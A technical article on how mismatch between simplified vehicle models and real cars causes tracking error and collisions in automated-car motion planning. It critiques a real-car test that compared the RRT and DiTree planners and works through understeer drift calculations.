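# Model mismatch in motion planning for automated cars: tracking error, collisions and assurance

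## How a planned path becomes a driven path

Motion planning is the part of an automated car's software that decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides the job into levels. Route planning picks the roads, behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre such as following, changing lanes or yielding, and trajectory planning computes where the car should be at each moment to complete the manoeuvre without hitting anything. Trajectory planning is the level where the software has to predict how the car will move.

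The prediction comes from a planning model, a small set of equations that approximates the car's motion. The equations mostly leave out tyre slip, flex in the steering joints and the motors' delay in responding, because the planner has to try a great many motions and start again several times a second. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* that a planner therefore needs a rather simple model and a rather low rate, around 5 to 10 plans per second.

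### The map and the planning model

A planning cycle starts with an obstacle map, which the software builds from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors. This is commonly an occupancy grid, a flat map divided into cells, each marked free or occupied. Hassidof, Jurgenson and Solovey (2025) plan on such a grid in *Train-Once Plan-Anywhere Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Diffusion Trees*. They assume that the planner has the position and shape of every obstacle before it starts, which is never true for a car on a public road.

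Next comes the planning model. The usual choice is the kinematic bicycle, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and lets both roll exactly where they point. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give its equations, which read as follows with δ for the steering angle:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

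Here x and y are the position of the midpoint of the rear axle, θ is the heading (the direction the car points), v is the forward speed, δ is the angle of the front wheel relative to the car body, and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. A dot means rate of change over time. In the equations for x and y, the rear axle moves in the direction the car points and never sideways. In the equation for θ, the car turns faster when it drives faster or steers more sharply, and more slowly when its wheelbase is longer.

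If a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase travels at 5 m/s with its front wheel at 10°, its heading changes by 5/2.7 × tan 10°, or about 0.33 radians (19°) per second. To predict a whole motion, the computer repeats this calculation in small time steps, each time moving the position a little along the heading and then turning the heading a little. Gammelli and colleagues describe better stepping methods, whose error shrinks much faster as the steps get shorter. But better methods and shorter steps reduce only the numerical error, not the error from equations that don't match the car.

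Dividing the turning rate by the speed gives the curvature of the path, tan δ / L. The tightest turn therefore has a radius of L divided by the tangent of the largest steering angle, as *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026) derives for parking. With 30° of steering, the rear axle of the car with the 2.7 m wheelbase follows a circle of 4.7 m radius and its front axle a circle of 5.4 m. The front swings 0.7 m wider than the rear, so a collision check has to cover the whole body, not just the point whose motion the equations describe. Because the curvature doesn't depend on speed, a car in this model with its wheel at a given angle follows the same circle at walking pace and at motorway speed, which no real car does.

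The dynamic bicycle keeps the two wheels and adds mass, yaw inertia (the car's resistance to turning about a vertical axis) and the tyre forces that push the car around a bend. A tyre produces sideways force only when it travels in a slightly different direction from the one it points in, and the angle between the two directions is the slip angle. *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model to a 2011 Nissan Leaf. With its values, a gentle bend at 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration requires a slip angle of about 1° at the front axle and half a degree at the rear. Because the front slips more, the car turns less than the steering angle implies and runs wide, an effect known as understeer. Understeer grows with speed, and the kinematic bicycle cannot represent it.

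Model names are not always reliable, so anyone judging a planner should read the equations. Hassidof and colleagues call their car model dynamic. It adds motor force and rolling resistance, but its equations for position and heading are still geometric, without any tyre slip.

### Searching for a motion

With a map and a model, the planner can look for a motion that reaches the goal. Sampling-based planners do this by trial. The best known is RRT, the rapidly-exploring random tree, which grows a tree of reachable states outward from the car's present one. In the version that respects the equations of motion, each round goes like this:

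1. Select a node. The planner draws a random state and finds the node already in the tree that lies nearest to it.
2. Pick an action. It draws a random command, such as a speed and a steering angle, and a duration.
3. Simulate. It runs the planning model forward from the node under that command.
4. Check for collision. It places the car's shape along the simulated segment and compares it with the obstacle map. If they overlap, the segment goes in the bin.
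5. Add to the tree. If they do not overlap, the end of the segment becomes a new node.

The loop ends when a node is close enough to the goal, and the planner then traces the path back to the start. Random draws explore well because a node at the edge of the tree has a lot of empty space around it. A random state is therefore more likely to lie nearest to that node than to one in the crowded middle, so the tree keeps growing outward. The search also needs many collision checks. In a typical run by Hassidof and colleagues, RRT and a related planner made about 800,000 of them per minute of planning. At that rate each check has to be fast, and theirs covers the robot with spheres and tests these against nearby grid cells.

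A learned planner gets its proposals from a neural network instead. The network may learn from recordings of human driving (imitation learning) or from trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), and many systems combine a network with a conventional planner. Learned planners differ in what they output. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a driving benchmark in which a planner returns a series of positions and headings that need not be drivable, and a separate controller turns them into feasible motion. DiTree, the planner of Hassidof and colleagues, is much closer to RRT. Its network replaces only the random action in step 2, proposing a sequence of commands suited to the nearby obstacles, while simulation and collision checking are unchanged. Learning therefore changes which motions DiTree tries, but the planning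 model still predicts where each one leads.

### From the path to the wheels

A path from a random tree is a chain of segments, each with its own randomly chosen command, so it tends to wander and jerk. Most systems smooth it before driving it. Hassidof and colleagues fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. The smoothed curve does not come from the bicycle equations, so it may bend more sharply than the car can turn. The collision check in step 4 also covered only the original path, so unless the software checks again after smoothing, even the idealised car could hit an obstacle while following the new curve.

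The tracker is a feedback controller that compares the car's position or heading with the planned path many times a second and adjusts the steering and acceleration to reduce the difference. Pure pursuit, the method used in the DiTree experiments, picks a point a short distance ahead on the path and steers along the circular arc that leads to it. Polack and colleagues instead start from the planner's steering command and add a correction based on the heading error. Their planner runs 10 times a second and their tracker 100 times, because fast correction makes the system robust to modelling errors and disturbances.

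The tracker usually doesn't take obstacles into account. Polack and colleagues write that the planner normally deals with obstacles, its path is "assumed to be safe within a certain margin", and the controller follows that path as well as it can. A car that has drifted 20 cm off its path therefore gets the same correction whether it has drifted towards a wall or towards open tarmac. If the planner plans a motion outside the range where its model holds, the tracker may be unable to follow it at all, however well it is tuned.

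The tracker's commands still have to pass through the steering and drive actuators. The simplest planning models have the front wheel reach its new angle instantly. *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026) adds one equation to the kinematic bicycle to correct this:

$$\dot{\delta} = \frac{\delta_{\text{cmd}} - \delta}{\tau}$$

Here δ_cmd is the commanded angle and τ is a time constant. After τ seconds the wheel has made about 63% of the change. For illustration, if τ is 0.2 s, a car at 5 m/s travels 1 m in that time, on a wider curve than the planner expected. Speed has the same problem, because the kinematic bicycle model lets the software set v directly, whereas a real car has to accelerate or brake to reach it. Play in the steering linkage and flex in its parts add further error.

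### Where the error enters

"Collision-free" describes the path that the planning model predicts. Even if the collision check is correct, the car can still hit something, because the path it drives may differ from the predicted one.

Model mismatch is the difference between what the planning model predicts and what the real car does under the same commands. Lyu and Liu (2026), in *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization*, write it for a single time step as

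$$\Delta(x_t, u_t) = f_t(x_t, u_t) - f_p(x_t, u_t)$$

where x_t is the car's state at time t (position, heading and so on), u_t is the command, f_p gives the next state according to the planner's model, and f_t gives the true next state. Each step starts from wherever the last one ended, so small differences accumulate along the path.

Comparing a model with the car under the same commands lets an engineer measure mismatch separately from everything else. Aertssen and colleagues drove their Leaf by hand and recorded its position to within about a centimetre. Every tenth of a second they started each model from the measured state, fed it the recorded steering and the measured change in speed, and compared its prediction for the next 5 seconds with where the car went. No planner or tracker was running, so neither could mask or add to the error. On a circle of about 23 m radius, at roughly 6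 m/s, the kinematic bicycle's sideways error averaged 0.38 m, which is fairly large for such a gentle manoeuvre.

Other faults also push the driven path away from the planned one, and a better planning model would cure none of them:

- Sensing error means that the map or the car's estimate of its own position is wrong. If the map puts a wall 10 cm too far away, the car loses 10 cm of room even when it follows its path exactly. An error in the car's own position is nastier, since the tracker can then report a near-perfect result while the car drives somewhere else.
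- Delay is the age of the information behind a command. At 5 m/s a position estimate that is 0.1 s old is half a metre out of date, unless the software predicts forward to make up for it. (Slow steering is a different matter. It is part of how the car responds to a command, so it counts as mismatch whenever the planning model omits it.)
- Computing time limits how much the planner can do before its next plan is due. Aertssen and colleagues point out that a more detailed model makes each prediction more expensive, which can force a shorter look ahead or less frequent updates. Curing mismatch with a heavier model can therefore make the car slower to react.

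These and model mismatch make up most of the sim-to-real gap, which covers every difference between simulated and real behaviour. Hu and colleagues also include the behaviour of other road users, which simulators reproduce only roughly. Attributing a planner's failure to the sim-to-real gap does not identify which fault to fix.

### Tracking error, clearance and margin

Tracking error is the distance between the car's planned and driven positions. Clearance is the distance between the planned car body and the nearest obstacle. Margin is the minimum clearance the planner must keep to allow for tracking error.

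Suppose a planned path takes the car past a parked van with 0.40 m of clearance, then past a concrete pillar with 0.20 m. If tracking error brings the car 0.25 m closer to each than planned, it clears the van by 0.15 m but scrapes the pillar. The collision check correctly passed both stretches, because the car would have touched nothing if it had followed the path exactly. With a margin of 0.30 m on each side, the planner would have rejected the stretch by the pillar and looked for another way round. But a car 1.8 m wide would then need a gap of 2.4 m, so the planner would also reject a 2.3 m gap that the car might well have driven through.

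Mismatch and tracking error are easy to confuse because both are measured in metres. The 0.38 m from the Leaf is mismatch, measured without correcting the model's prediction. A good tracker on the same car could keep the tracking error well below that, because it steers back towards the path long before 5 seconds have passed. A badly tuned tracker could exceed 0.38 m even with a perfect planning model.

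Tracking error also depends on which planned position the car is compared with. It can be measured to the nearest point on the path or to the point planned for that moment. A car that is exactly on its path but half a metre behind schedule has a tracking error of zero by the first measure and 0.5 m by the second. Being late is harmless near a parked van but may not be near a cyclist crossing the road, because the planner checked for collisions at the time it expected the car to be there. Hassidof and colleagues used the nearest-point distance when they drove a real car along RRT and DiTree paths among stationary obstacles. Most of the RRT runs ended in collisions.

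## A real-car test without calibration

Hassidof and colleagues tested a real car at a single sharp corner, where it drove ten paths from RRT and ten from DiTree. It hit an obstacle in 8 of the 10 RRT runs and in none of the DiTree runs. Both planners predicted the car's motion with the same planning model, which had not been fitted to the car. The results show that the choice of path matters a lot when the planning model is poor, but the experiment is too small and simple to show that a learned planner makes calibration unnecessary.

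### How DiTree picks its motions

The network that replaces RRT's random commands takes as input the state at the selected node, a target state, and a small piece of the occupancy grid around the node. Hassidof and colleagues express the target and the grid relative to the car, so a left turn between two walls gives the network much the same input wherever it occurs on the map. This helps explain why training on one maze was enough for planning in others.

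The network is a flow matching model, closely related to the diffusion models that generate images. It starts from random numbers and shifts them, in one or more steps, towards a command sequence that resembles its training examples. More steps give better sequences but take longer. A single step worked best in DiTree, apparently because a tree search gains more from many rough suggestions than from a few better ones. Even so, the network takes up 94% of the planning time, and DiTree makes only about 10,500 collision checks per minute, against RRT's 800,000.

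Each new branch is 64 commands long, and the network updates its proposal as the simulated car moves into new surroundings. The target is the goal in 85% of cases and a random state in the rest, which keeps the tree from getting stuck at the same obstacle.

The training examples came from simulation rather than human drivers. A*, a standard shortest-path search, found routes through the maze on a grid, and a simple feedback controller drove the simulated car along them. Hassidof and colleagues kept only the runs without collisions. They also removed states close to obstacles, but don't give the distance they used.

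The trained network therefore tends to propose motions that stay away from walls. Hassidof and colleagues write that the training trajectories "inherently maintain a safety margin", but DiTree does not require the paths it plans to keep a minimum clearance. Its collision check is the same yes-or-no test as RRT's, and it passes a path that clears a wall by a centimetre. The proof that DiTree eventually finds a path also requires a network that can propose any command sequence, including ones that graze an obstacle.

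### Results in simulation

The simulated tests covered 15 scenarios, with 20 runs of up to two minutes in each. A run succeeded if the planner found a collision-free path in time. Hassidof and colleagues compared DiTree with three other planners: RRT, SST (a relative of RRT that prunes its tree to keep better paths) and a diffusion policy, which is the same trained network without a tree. They tested the planners on the car and on the ant, a simulated four-legged robot that is much harder to control.

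| Planner | Car: success | Car: mean planning time | Ant: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRT | 45.0% | 67 s | 0% |
| SST | 47.3% | 66 s | 0% |
| Diffusion policy alone | 46.0% | 21 s | 7.3% |
| DiTree | 73.3% | 23 s | 35.7% |

Each percentage comes from 300 runs, and the times are for successful runs only. Results varied a lot between scenarios. In seven of them DiTree found a path for the car in all 20 runs, and in two others it was the only planner that found any path. But in the Corridor scenario it succeeded in 2 of 20 runs, while the other three planners succeeded every time. Most nodes in its tree were positions from which the car could no longer avoid a collision, so the search wasted time on them. Hassidof and colleagues suggested pruning such nodes. *Robot Navigation Using a Diffusion Model*, a Technion student project, later added pruning to DiTree, which improved both speed and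 success rate in many scenarios.

The ant results may be slightly optimistic. Talmi (2026), in *Optimizing H-Graph Hybridization for Diffusion-Guided RRT*, reran the trained ant planner in a default configuration, and it reached the goal in 11 of 44 attempts (25%). With so few attempts, the lower success rate could be due to chance.

None of these figures reflects tracking error, because each simulated run ended once the planner found a path. The 30% higher success rate that Hassidof and colleagues claim on their project page comes from simulation, although they claim it for a car tested "in simulation and on a real race track". On the real car, they counted collisions, not planning successes.

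### Twenty runs round one corner

For the real test, Hassidof and colleagues set up a corner like one on a race track, with physical obstacles and a matching map. Each planner produced ten paths for it. They left out SST and the diffusion policy because, they said, SST behaves much like RRT and the diffusion policy much like DiTree.

A cubic spline smoothed each path, and a pure-pursuit tracker followed it. OptiTrack, a motion-capture system, measured the car's position using cameras around the room that follow markers on the car. Motion capture is very accurate, and the paths were computed before the car set off, so sensing error and computing time probably contributed little to any problems. The likely causes are model mismatch, the tracker, the smoothing and delay.

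Hassidof and colleagues describe two kinds of collision in the RRT runs. Some came from overshoot at tight manoeuvres. When a car reaches a sharp bend, the front wheels need time to turn and the tyres slip a little, so the car runs wide of the planned curve. If the tracker then corrects late, the car can swing across to the other side. Other collisions happened where the planned path ran close to an obstacle. There, an ordinary tracking error that would be harmless in the middle of the track is enough to make the car touch a wall 10 cm away.

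A lower speed or a better tracker reduces overshoot, while a path that runs close to a wall needs more clearance. There is no count of how many collisions each problem caused.

The tracking error, measured from each recorded position to the nearest point on the planned path, averaged 0.5 m for RRT and 0.28 m for DiTree. There are a few reasons to be careful with these averages:

- The nearest-point distance ignores lateness. It can also understate the error on a path that loops, because the nearest point may belong to a different part of the loop. At least one RRT path had a loop.
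- In that same run, hitting an obstacle upset the tracking. Hassidof and colleagues don't mention leaving out the part after the impact, so some of RRT's 0.5 m may be a result of collisions and not a cause of them.
- They give no spread between runs, so there is no way to calculate how firm the difference is.

The racing experiments in *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) took place in an empty room, with a track that existed only in software. A car that left the track hit nothing, so no impacts distorted its recorded motion.

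Even DiTree's car strayed from its path by 0.28 m on average, which is a lot for a small car in a small room. It hit nothing because there was enough free space where it strayed.

### Which car the planning model describes

The planning model has six state variables: position x and y, heading ψ, speed v, throttle D and steering angle δ. Its equations are

$$\dot{x} = v\cos(\psi + c_1\delta), \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin(\psi + c_1\delta)$$

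$$\dot{\psi} = v\,c_2\,\delta, \qquad \dot{v} = \frac{F_x}{m}\cos(c_1\delta)$$

$$F_x = D\,(c_{m1} - c_{m2}v) - \left[c_{r0}\tanh(c_{r3}v) + c_{r2}v^2\right]$$

In these equations F_x is the force along the car and m is the car's mass. The first term of F_x is the motor's push, which weakens as speed rises, and the other two are resistance. The constant c₁ is the distance from the rear axle to the centre of gravity as a share of the wheelbase, and c₂ is one divided by the wheelbase.

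The equations for x, y and ψ are again those of the kinematic bicycle, written for the centre of gravity and simplified for small steering angles, so the model car never runs wide, however fast it corners. The label "dynamic" fits the motion along the road, since the car takes time to change its speed and steering angle, but not the sideways motion, which matters most at a sharp corner.

The model and its parameters come from Kloeser, Schoels and colleagues (2020), who used the model in *NMPC for Racing Using a Singularity-Free Path-Parametric Model with Obstacle Avoidance* to race a Kyosho dNaNo, a 43-gram toy car at 1:43 scale. They knew that the model ignores tyre slip, so they measured where it stops working. They drove the car round circles of 30, 50 and 70 cm radius at increasing speeds and compared the steering angle it needed with the angle in simulation. The harder the car cornered,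 the more extra steering it needed, which is understeer. Their controller worked best with sideways acceleration capped at 4 m/s², which they added as a separate constraint.

Copying the equations without the constraint removes the cap on lateral acceleration, and Hassidof and colleagues mention no such constraint. One modified copy of acados' *bicycle model*, example code for the optimisation software that Kloeser and colleagues used, sets the wheelbase to 6.7 cm. With that wheelbase and the front wheel at 17°, the model car's lateral acceleration reaches 4 m/s² at just under 1 m/s. At 3 m/s the same bend would require about 40 m/s², four times the acceleration of gravity. No ordinary tyre can provide that, but the model still predicts that the car follows the bend exactly.

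Default values can also contain mistakes. The copy of the code has the same mass and motor constants as Kloeser and colleagues' published table, but the two resistance constants are swapped. This makes no difference at 1 m/s, but when coasting at 3 m/s, the car slows down at 2.4 m/s² with the published values and at 1.5 m/s² with those in the code. Since Hassidof and colleagues took the defaults "provided by the implementation" and don't list them, it is impossible to tell which values their planner used.

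They also don't give the name, size or speed of the car they drove. The best clue is that Solovey's lab hosts a student team in F1TENTH, a research racing series. The team has four cars, according to Technion's *F1Tenth* page. F1TENTH cars, which *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025) surveys under the platform's newer name, RoboRacer, are typically 1:10 scale.

If the test used one of these cars and the planner kept the default parameters, its model described a car about a quarter of the real one's size. A typical 2.7 m wheelbase scales to 27 cm at 1:10 but to about 6 cm at 1:43. With the front wheel at 17°, the default model turns with a radius of 0.22 m, while a car with a 27 cm wheelbase needs about 0.9 m. The planner could then have planned bends that the car could not follow at any speed, and no tracker could have corrected this. This would explain the overshoot in tight manoeuvres, but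 it remains a guess until the car is identified.

### What ten runs per planner can show

Chance is not a credible explanation for the difference in collisions. If the choice of planner made no difference and 8 of the 20 runs were going to end in a collision anyway, all 8 would belong to the same planner in only 90 of the 125,970 possible ways to choose them. The probability of that is about 0.0007. This is Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples because it calculates the probability exactly instead of approximating it.

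The size of the difference is much less certain. The exact 95% interval for the collision rate is about 44% to 97% for RRT and 0 to 31% for DiTree. A planner with a 25% collision rate would still have a 6% chance of completing ten runs without a collision. To bring DiTree's upper limit down to 1%, the car would have to complete about 370 runs without a collision.

The twenty runs sample the randomness in the two searches, so they indicate how RRT and DiTree paths compare for this car, this corner and this tracker. They give almost no information about a different bend, a slippery floor or a higher speed, and more runs round the same corner wouldn't change that. Hassidof and colleagues also don't report the order of the runs, which could matter. If the RRT runs all came last, on a weaker battery or dustier tyres, part of the difference would come from the car's condition rather than the planning.

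### Clearance, smoothness and length

Hassidof and colleagues reason that because both planners use the same underlying algorithm, the learned sampling must explain the better result. This is broadly right, although in their simulated comparison RRT ran in a C++ library and DiTree in their own Python code. But the learned sampling changes several properties of a path at once, any of which could have prevented the collisions.

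Their own explanation is clearance. The network learned from data without states near obstacles, so its paths should keep further away from them. That seems plausible, and Talmi similarly says that random sampling probes areas close to obstacles that the network would skip. But Talmi measured path lengths, and neither study reports clearances. Measuring the smallest clearance for the twenty planned paths at the corner would not have required any driving.

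Smoothness is another candidate, because a tracker follows a gentle curve more closely than a jerky one, whatever the distance to the nearest wall. *DiffSlack* (2026) supports this. In the driving simulator CARLA, the same tracker followed 2,000 collision-free paths from each of several learned planners, and it was most accurate on the smoothest and most evenly spaced paths. Two of the other planners satisfied the planning constraints better than a simpler baseline, but the tracker followed their paths slightly less well. On a real vehicle, eight of the smooth paths had a mean sideways error of 0.046 m. That figure can't be compared with the 0.28 m in the DiTree test, which used a different vehicle and tracker, but it does suggest that the shape of a path affects how well a car follows it.

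Smoothing the paths afterwards doesn't make the comparison fair to RRT, because a spline may stray further from a zigzag path than from one that is already smooth. Some of the RRT collisions may therefore have happened even if the car had followed the smoothed path exactly.

DiTree's paths were also shorter, by 25 to 50% in simulation, which leaves fewer places for something to go wrong, but length alone is unlikely to explain the result. Suppose every metre carried the same risk and DiTree's paths were half as long as RRT's. If RRT's collision rate was 80%, DiTree's would be 55%, and the probability of ten runs without a collision would be about 0.03%. Even if RRT's true rate was only 44%, that probability would be about 5.5%.

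Three further sets of runs would have done much to separate these explanations:

- RRT with enlarged obstacles. If the collisions disappeared, clearance would be the main cause, and a planner could get the same benefit without any training. RRT might find fewer paths, since it already failed in more than half of its simulated runs.
- Both planners with a model fitted to the car. If RRT's collisions mostly disappeared, the poor planning model would be to blame.
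- Both planners with a better tracker. If only the overshoot collisions disappeared, the remaining ones would point to clearance.

Talmi's version of the planner has a setting that blends the two samplers, from pure RRT proposals to pure network output. A test that varied this setting would not separate the effects of smoothness and closeness to obstacles, because the setting changes both together.

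### The reason for skipping identification

Hassidof and colleagues accept that the default parameters made the paths harder to track. They argue that testing with them is closer to real use, where accurate system identification is often infeasible because the car and the track change over time.

Grip depends on the surface, the temperature and tyre wear, so a fitted model may be wrong within days. A planner whose paths remain drivable with outdated parameters is therefore useful, and testing with deliberately poor parameters is a reasonable way to look for one.

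However, the argument doesn't fit this model, which has no parameter for grip. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on the distances between the axles and the centre of gravity, so they don't change from day to day. Kloeser and colleagues measured those distances directly, and got the motor and resistance values from runs in which the car sped up and slowed down. Changes in the battery or the floor could affect the motor and resistance values, but the wheelbase can be measured quickly with a ruler.

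Fitting a more detailed model was probably within reach as well. The Technion team's page lists gathering data for kinematic and dynamic models as one of its hardware group's jobs. *Beyond Constant Parameters* used a 1:8 racer, also measured with OptiTrack, and its model included tyre forces. At the Czech Technical University, the brief for a master's thesis, *Optimální řízení autonomního závodního auta F1/10* (optimal control of an autonomous F1/10 racing car), asks a single student to identify both a kinematic and a dynamic model and then build a controller on top. This suggests that identifying a model of a car this size is an ordinary task, though the brief doesn't show that the work succeeded.

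Fitting the model's parameters to the car would not have removed the mismatch. Kloeser and colleagues used fitted parameters and capped sideways acceleration, but their real car took 6.5 s to complete a lap that took 5.02 s in simulation, and it still understeered when cornering at the cap. Hassidof and colleagues list their approximate model among DiTree's limitations and suggest learning a more accurate one or training a controller to allow for the difference between simulation and reality.

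The greater loss from skipping identification is that nobody knows how large the mismatch was. In the abstract of their August 2025 preprint, Hassidof and colleagues claim "robustness even under severe sim-to-real gaps", but they have no measurement showing that the gap was severe. Their abstract in the conference proceedings does not mention the real car. A more informative test would fit the model first and then add errors of known size, for example by making the wheelbase 10%, 20% and then 40% too short. Counting collisions at each level would show how much mismatch each planner's paths can tolerate.

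## Choosing the planning model

The kinematic bicycle model is good enough as long as tyre slip moves the car by less than the planner's safety margin. An engineer can estimate that movement before the first test drive from the car's mass, wheelbase, centre of gravity and tyre stiffness. The estimate uses the dynamic bicycle model, the simplest model that includes slip.

### Tyre forces and understeer

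The dynamic bicycle adds two quantities to the car's state: the sideways speed v_y of the centre of gravity, and the yaw rate r, which is how fast the heading changes. Lyu and Liu give one equation for each:

$$M(\dot{v}_y + v r) = F_f + F_r, \qquad I_z\,\dot{r} = l_f F_f - l_r F_r$$

M is the car's mass, I_z its yaw inertia, F_f and F_r the sideways forces at the front and rear axles, and l_f and l_r the distances from the centre of gravity to each axle. In the first equation, the two tyre forces together push the car sideways. In the second, the front force turns the car into the bend and the rear force resists the turn.

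Each force depends on the slip angle at its axle. For small angles,

$$\alpha_f = \delta - \frac{v_y + l_f r}{v}, \qquad \alpha_r = -\frac{v_y - l_r r}{v}, \qquad F_f = C_f\alpha_f, \qquad F_r = C_r\alpha_r$$

C_f and C_r are the front and rear cornering stiffnesses, the sideways force per radian of slip. For the Nissan Leaf, Aertssen and colleagues fitted 70,000 N/rad at the front and 106,000 N/rad at the rear. They used only data below 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration and 2° of slip, because at larger angles the force levels off and is no longer proportional to slip.

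Understeer follows from these equations. In a steady turn the yaw rate is constant, so the front and rear forces must balance in the second equation, and together they must supply M times the sideways acceleration. The front axle therefore carries a share l_r/L of the total and the rear axle l_f/L. Dividing each force by its stiffness gives the slip angles. Subtracting one slip formula from the other gives α_f − α_r = δ − Lr/v, and r/v is the curvature the car actually drives. If κ = δ/L is the curvature that the kinematic model predicts, the result is

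$$\kappa_{\text{car}} = \frac{\kappa}{1 + K_u v^2}, \qquad K_u = \frac{M}{L^2}\left(\frac{l_r}{C_f} - \frac{l_f}{C_r}\right)$$

A positive K_u means understeer. Soft front tyres or weight far forward increase K_u. With the Leaf's values, K_u is 0.0023 s²/m², so the car's turning radius is about 8% larger than the kinematic model predicts at 6 m/s and about a third larger at 12 m/s.

### How far the car drifts

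The car also needs time to reach a steady turn. Lyu and Liu simulate a car that is driving straight when its front wheel jumps to the angle that should produce curvature κ and stays there. They calculate how far outside the planned arc the car is after T seconds.

At the first instant the car is neither moving sideways nor turning. The rear slip angle is zero, the front slip angle equals δ, and the sideways acceleration is Cδ/M. The kinematic model assumes that the car already has the acceleration v²κ that the arc requires. Since δ = Lκ, the shortfall is

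$$v^2\kappa - \frac{CL}{M}\kappa = (v^2 - v_c^2)\,\kappa, \qquad v_c = \sqrt{\frac{CL}{M}}$$

Lyu and Liu call v_c the characteristic speed. Above it the car at first runs wide, and below it the car at first turns in too sharply. They use the average of the two axles for C, although only the front tyres act at this instant. For the Leaf, the average gives a v_c of 12.2 m/s and the front value gives 10.9 m/s.

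If the initial shortfall lasted for the whole horizon, the car would drift outward by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 - v_c^2)\,\kappa\,T^2$$

In fact the tyre forces settle after about 0.2 s, and from then on the problem is understeer. The car turns too slowly by a constant amount Δr, its heading error grows steadily, and the drift approaches

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\Delta r\,T^2, \qquad \Delta r = v\kappa\,\frac{K_u v^2}{1 + K_u v^2}$$

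Both limits are proportional to curvature and to the square of the horizon, and both grow at least as fast as the square of the speed.

The example car has a mass of 1,500 kg, a 2.7 m wheelbase and a stiffness of 80,000 N/rad on each axle, so v_c is √(80,000 × 2.7 / 1,500) = 12 m/s. At 15 m/s on a curvature of 0.015 per metre, a radius of 67 m, the sideways acceleration is 3.4 m/s². Most drivers would find this bend unremarkable. Over 1.5 s the initial limit gives a drift of ½ × (225 − 144) × 0.015 × 2.25 = 1.37 m, and the settled limit gives 0.56 m. The simulated car drifted 1.04 m, which is about as much room as a car has on either side in a normal lane.

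The formulas above correct two errors in Lyu and Liu's paper. Their formula for K_u has the two stiffnesses swapped. This makes no difference for a car with equal stiffness on both axles, but with the Leaf's values it gives a negative K_u, which describes a car that turns more sharply than its steering angle implies. Their formula for Δr lacks a factor of v. They also give the settled drift coefficient for this example as about 0.15 m/s², when it should be 0.25.

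### Checking the scaling

Lyu and Liu varied speed, curvature and horizon one at a time:

| Varied | Held fixed | Simulated drift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 12 to 18 m/s | 0.015 per metre, 1.5 s | 0.42 to 1.94 m |
| Curvature, 0.004 to 0.015 per metre | 14 m/s, 1.5 s | 0.22 to 0.80 m |
| Horizon, 0.5 to 3 s | 15 m/s, 0.015 per metre | 0.18 to 3.13 m |

Drift grows almost in proportion to curvature, with 3.75 times the curvature giving 3.6 times the drift. It grows faster than the square of speed. Between 12 and 18 m/s, v² increases 2.25 times and drift 4.6 times. Lyu and Liu fit drift = 0.344 v²κ to 20 combinations of speed and curvature, and they base their margin rule on the same form. But at the curvature used in this speed comparison, the coefficient is 0.19 at 12 m/s and 0.40 at 18 m/s, so a single average coefficient is too small at the higher speeds, where drift matters most.

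At 12 m/s, the characteristic speed, the initial limit is zero, yet the simulated car drifted 0.42 m. Solving the dynamic equations shows that the sideways acceleration starts at the required 2.2 m/s², drops to 1.4 m/s² within about a tenth of a second, and then recovers to only 1.9 m/s². It drops because the front slip angle shrinks as soon as the car begins to move sideways and turn, before the rear tyres have built up their force. The formula for the initial limit misses this shortfall because it uses only the acceleration at the start.

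The horizon sweep also departs from the formula. Lyu and Liu write that doubling the horizon quadruples the margin needed, but from 1.5 to 3 s their own drift grows only threefold. For this car at 15 m/s, the solution of the equations after the first few tenths of a second is close to

$$0.25\,T^2 + 0.38\,T - 0.08 \ \text{metres}$$

The middle term comes mostly from the late start into the bend, which leaves the heading behind by a fixed amount. The term matters more at short horizons. At 0.5 s, the drift is 0.18 m, which exceeds the initial limit of 0.15 m that Lyu and Liu present as an upper bound.

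The 1.04 m probably understates the drift, because it seems to compare the dynamic car's centre of gravity with an arc planned for the rear axle. The same solution closely reproduces the simulated values under that assumption. The centre of gravity is 1.5 m ahead of the rear axle and swings inward by about 0.4 m as the car turns through 15°. Using the rear axle in both models gives a drift of about 1.4 m, slightly more than the initial limit. An engineer who repeats the calculation should track the same point on the car in both models.

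Three assumptions limit what the numbers mean for a real car:

- Nobody steers. The wheel stays at a fixed angle, so the drift is pure mismatch and not tracking error. In a separate simulation with a steering controller, the largest drift was 5.3 cm, but that controller predicted the car's motion with the same dynamic equations as the simulated car, so it had no mismatch to correct.
- The tyres are linear. Lyu and Liu limit their analysis to about 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), but the top of their speed sweep reaches 4.9 m/s². Real tyres would give less force there, and the car would drift further.
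- The wheel turns instantly. Lyu and Liu write that a car with sluggish steering needs extra margin.

The example car also understeers only a third as much as the Leaf. With the Leaf's K_u, the settled part of the drift in the same bend would be about 1.3 m instead of 0.56 m.

### What real cars do below the characteristic speed

Lyu and Liu describe the region below the characteristic speed as safe because the first response is inward, but the Leaf ran wide there too. Aertssen and colleagues compared the kinematic bicycle, the dynamic bicycle with linear tyres, and a dynamic bicycle with the Magic Formula, a standard nonlinear tyre curve. They ran three tests on a gentle circle of the same radius, at roughly 6, 10 and 12 m/s, and the kinematic bicycle's 0.38 m error came from the slowest.

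| Sideways acceleration | Kinematic | Dynamic, linear tyres | Dynamic, nonlinear tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.38 m | 0.01 m | 0.00 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.20 m | −0.30 m | −0.33 m |
| 6 m/s² | 2.88 m | −0.46 m | −0.67 m |

The figures are mean sideways errors over 5 s predictions. A positive value means the model predicted a tighter circle than the car drove. An error that grows with the square of time ends up at three times its mean, so the kinematic model's error at the end of each prediction was probably much larger than the mean in the table.

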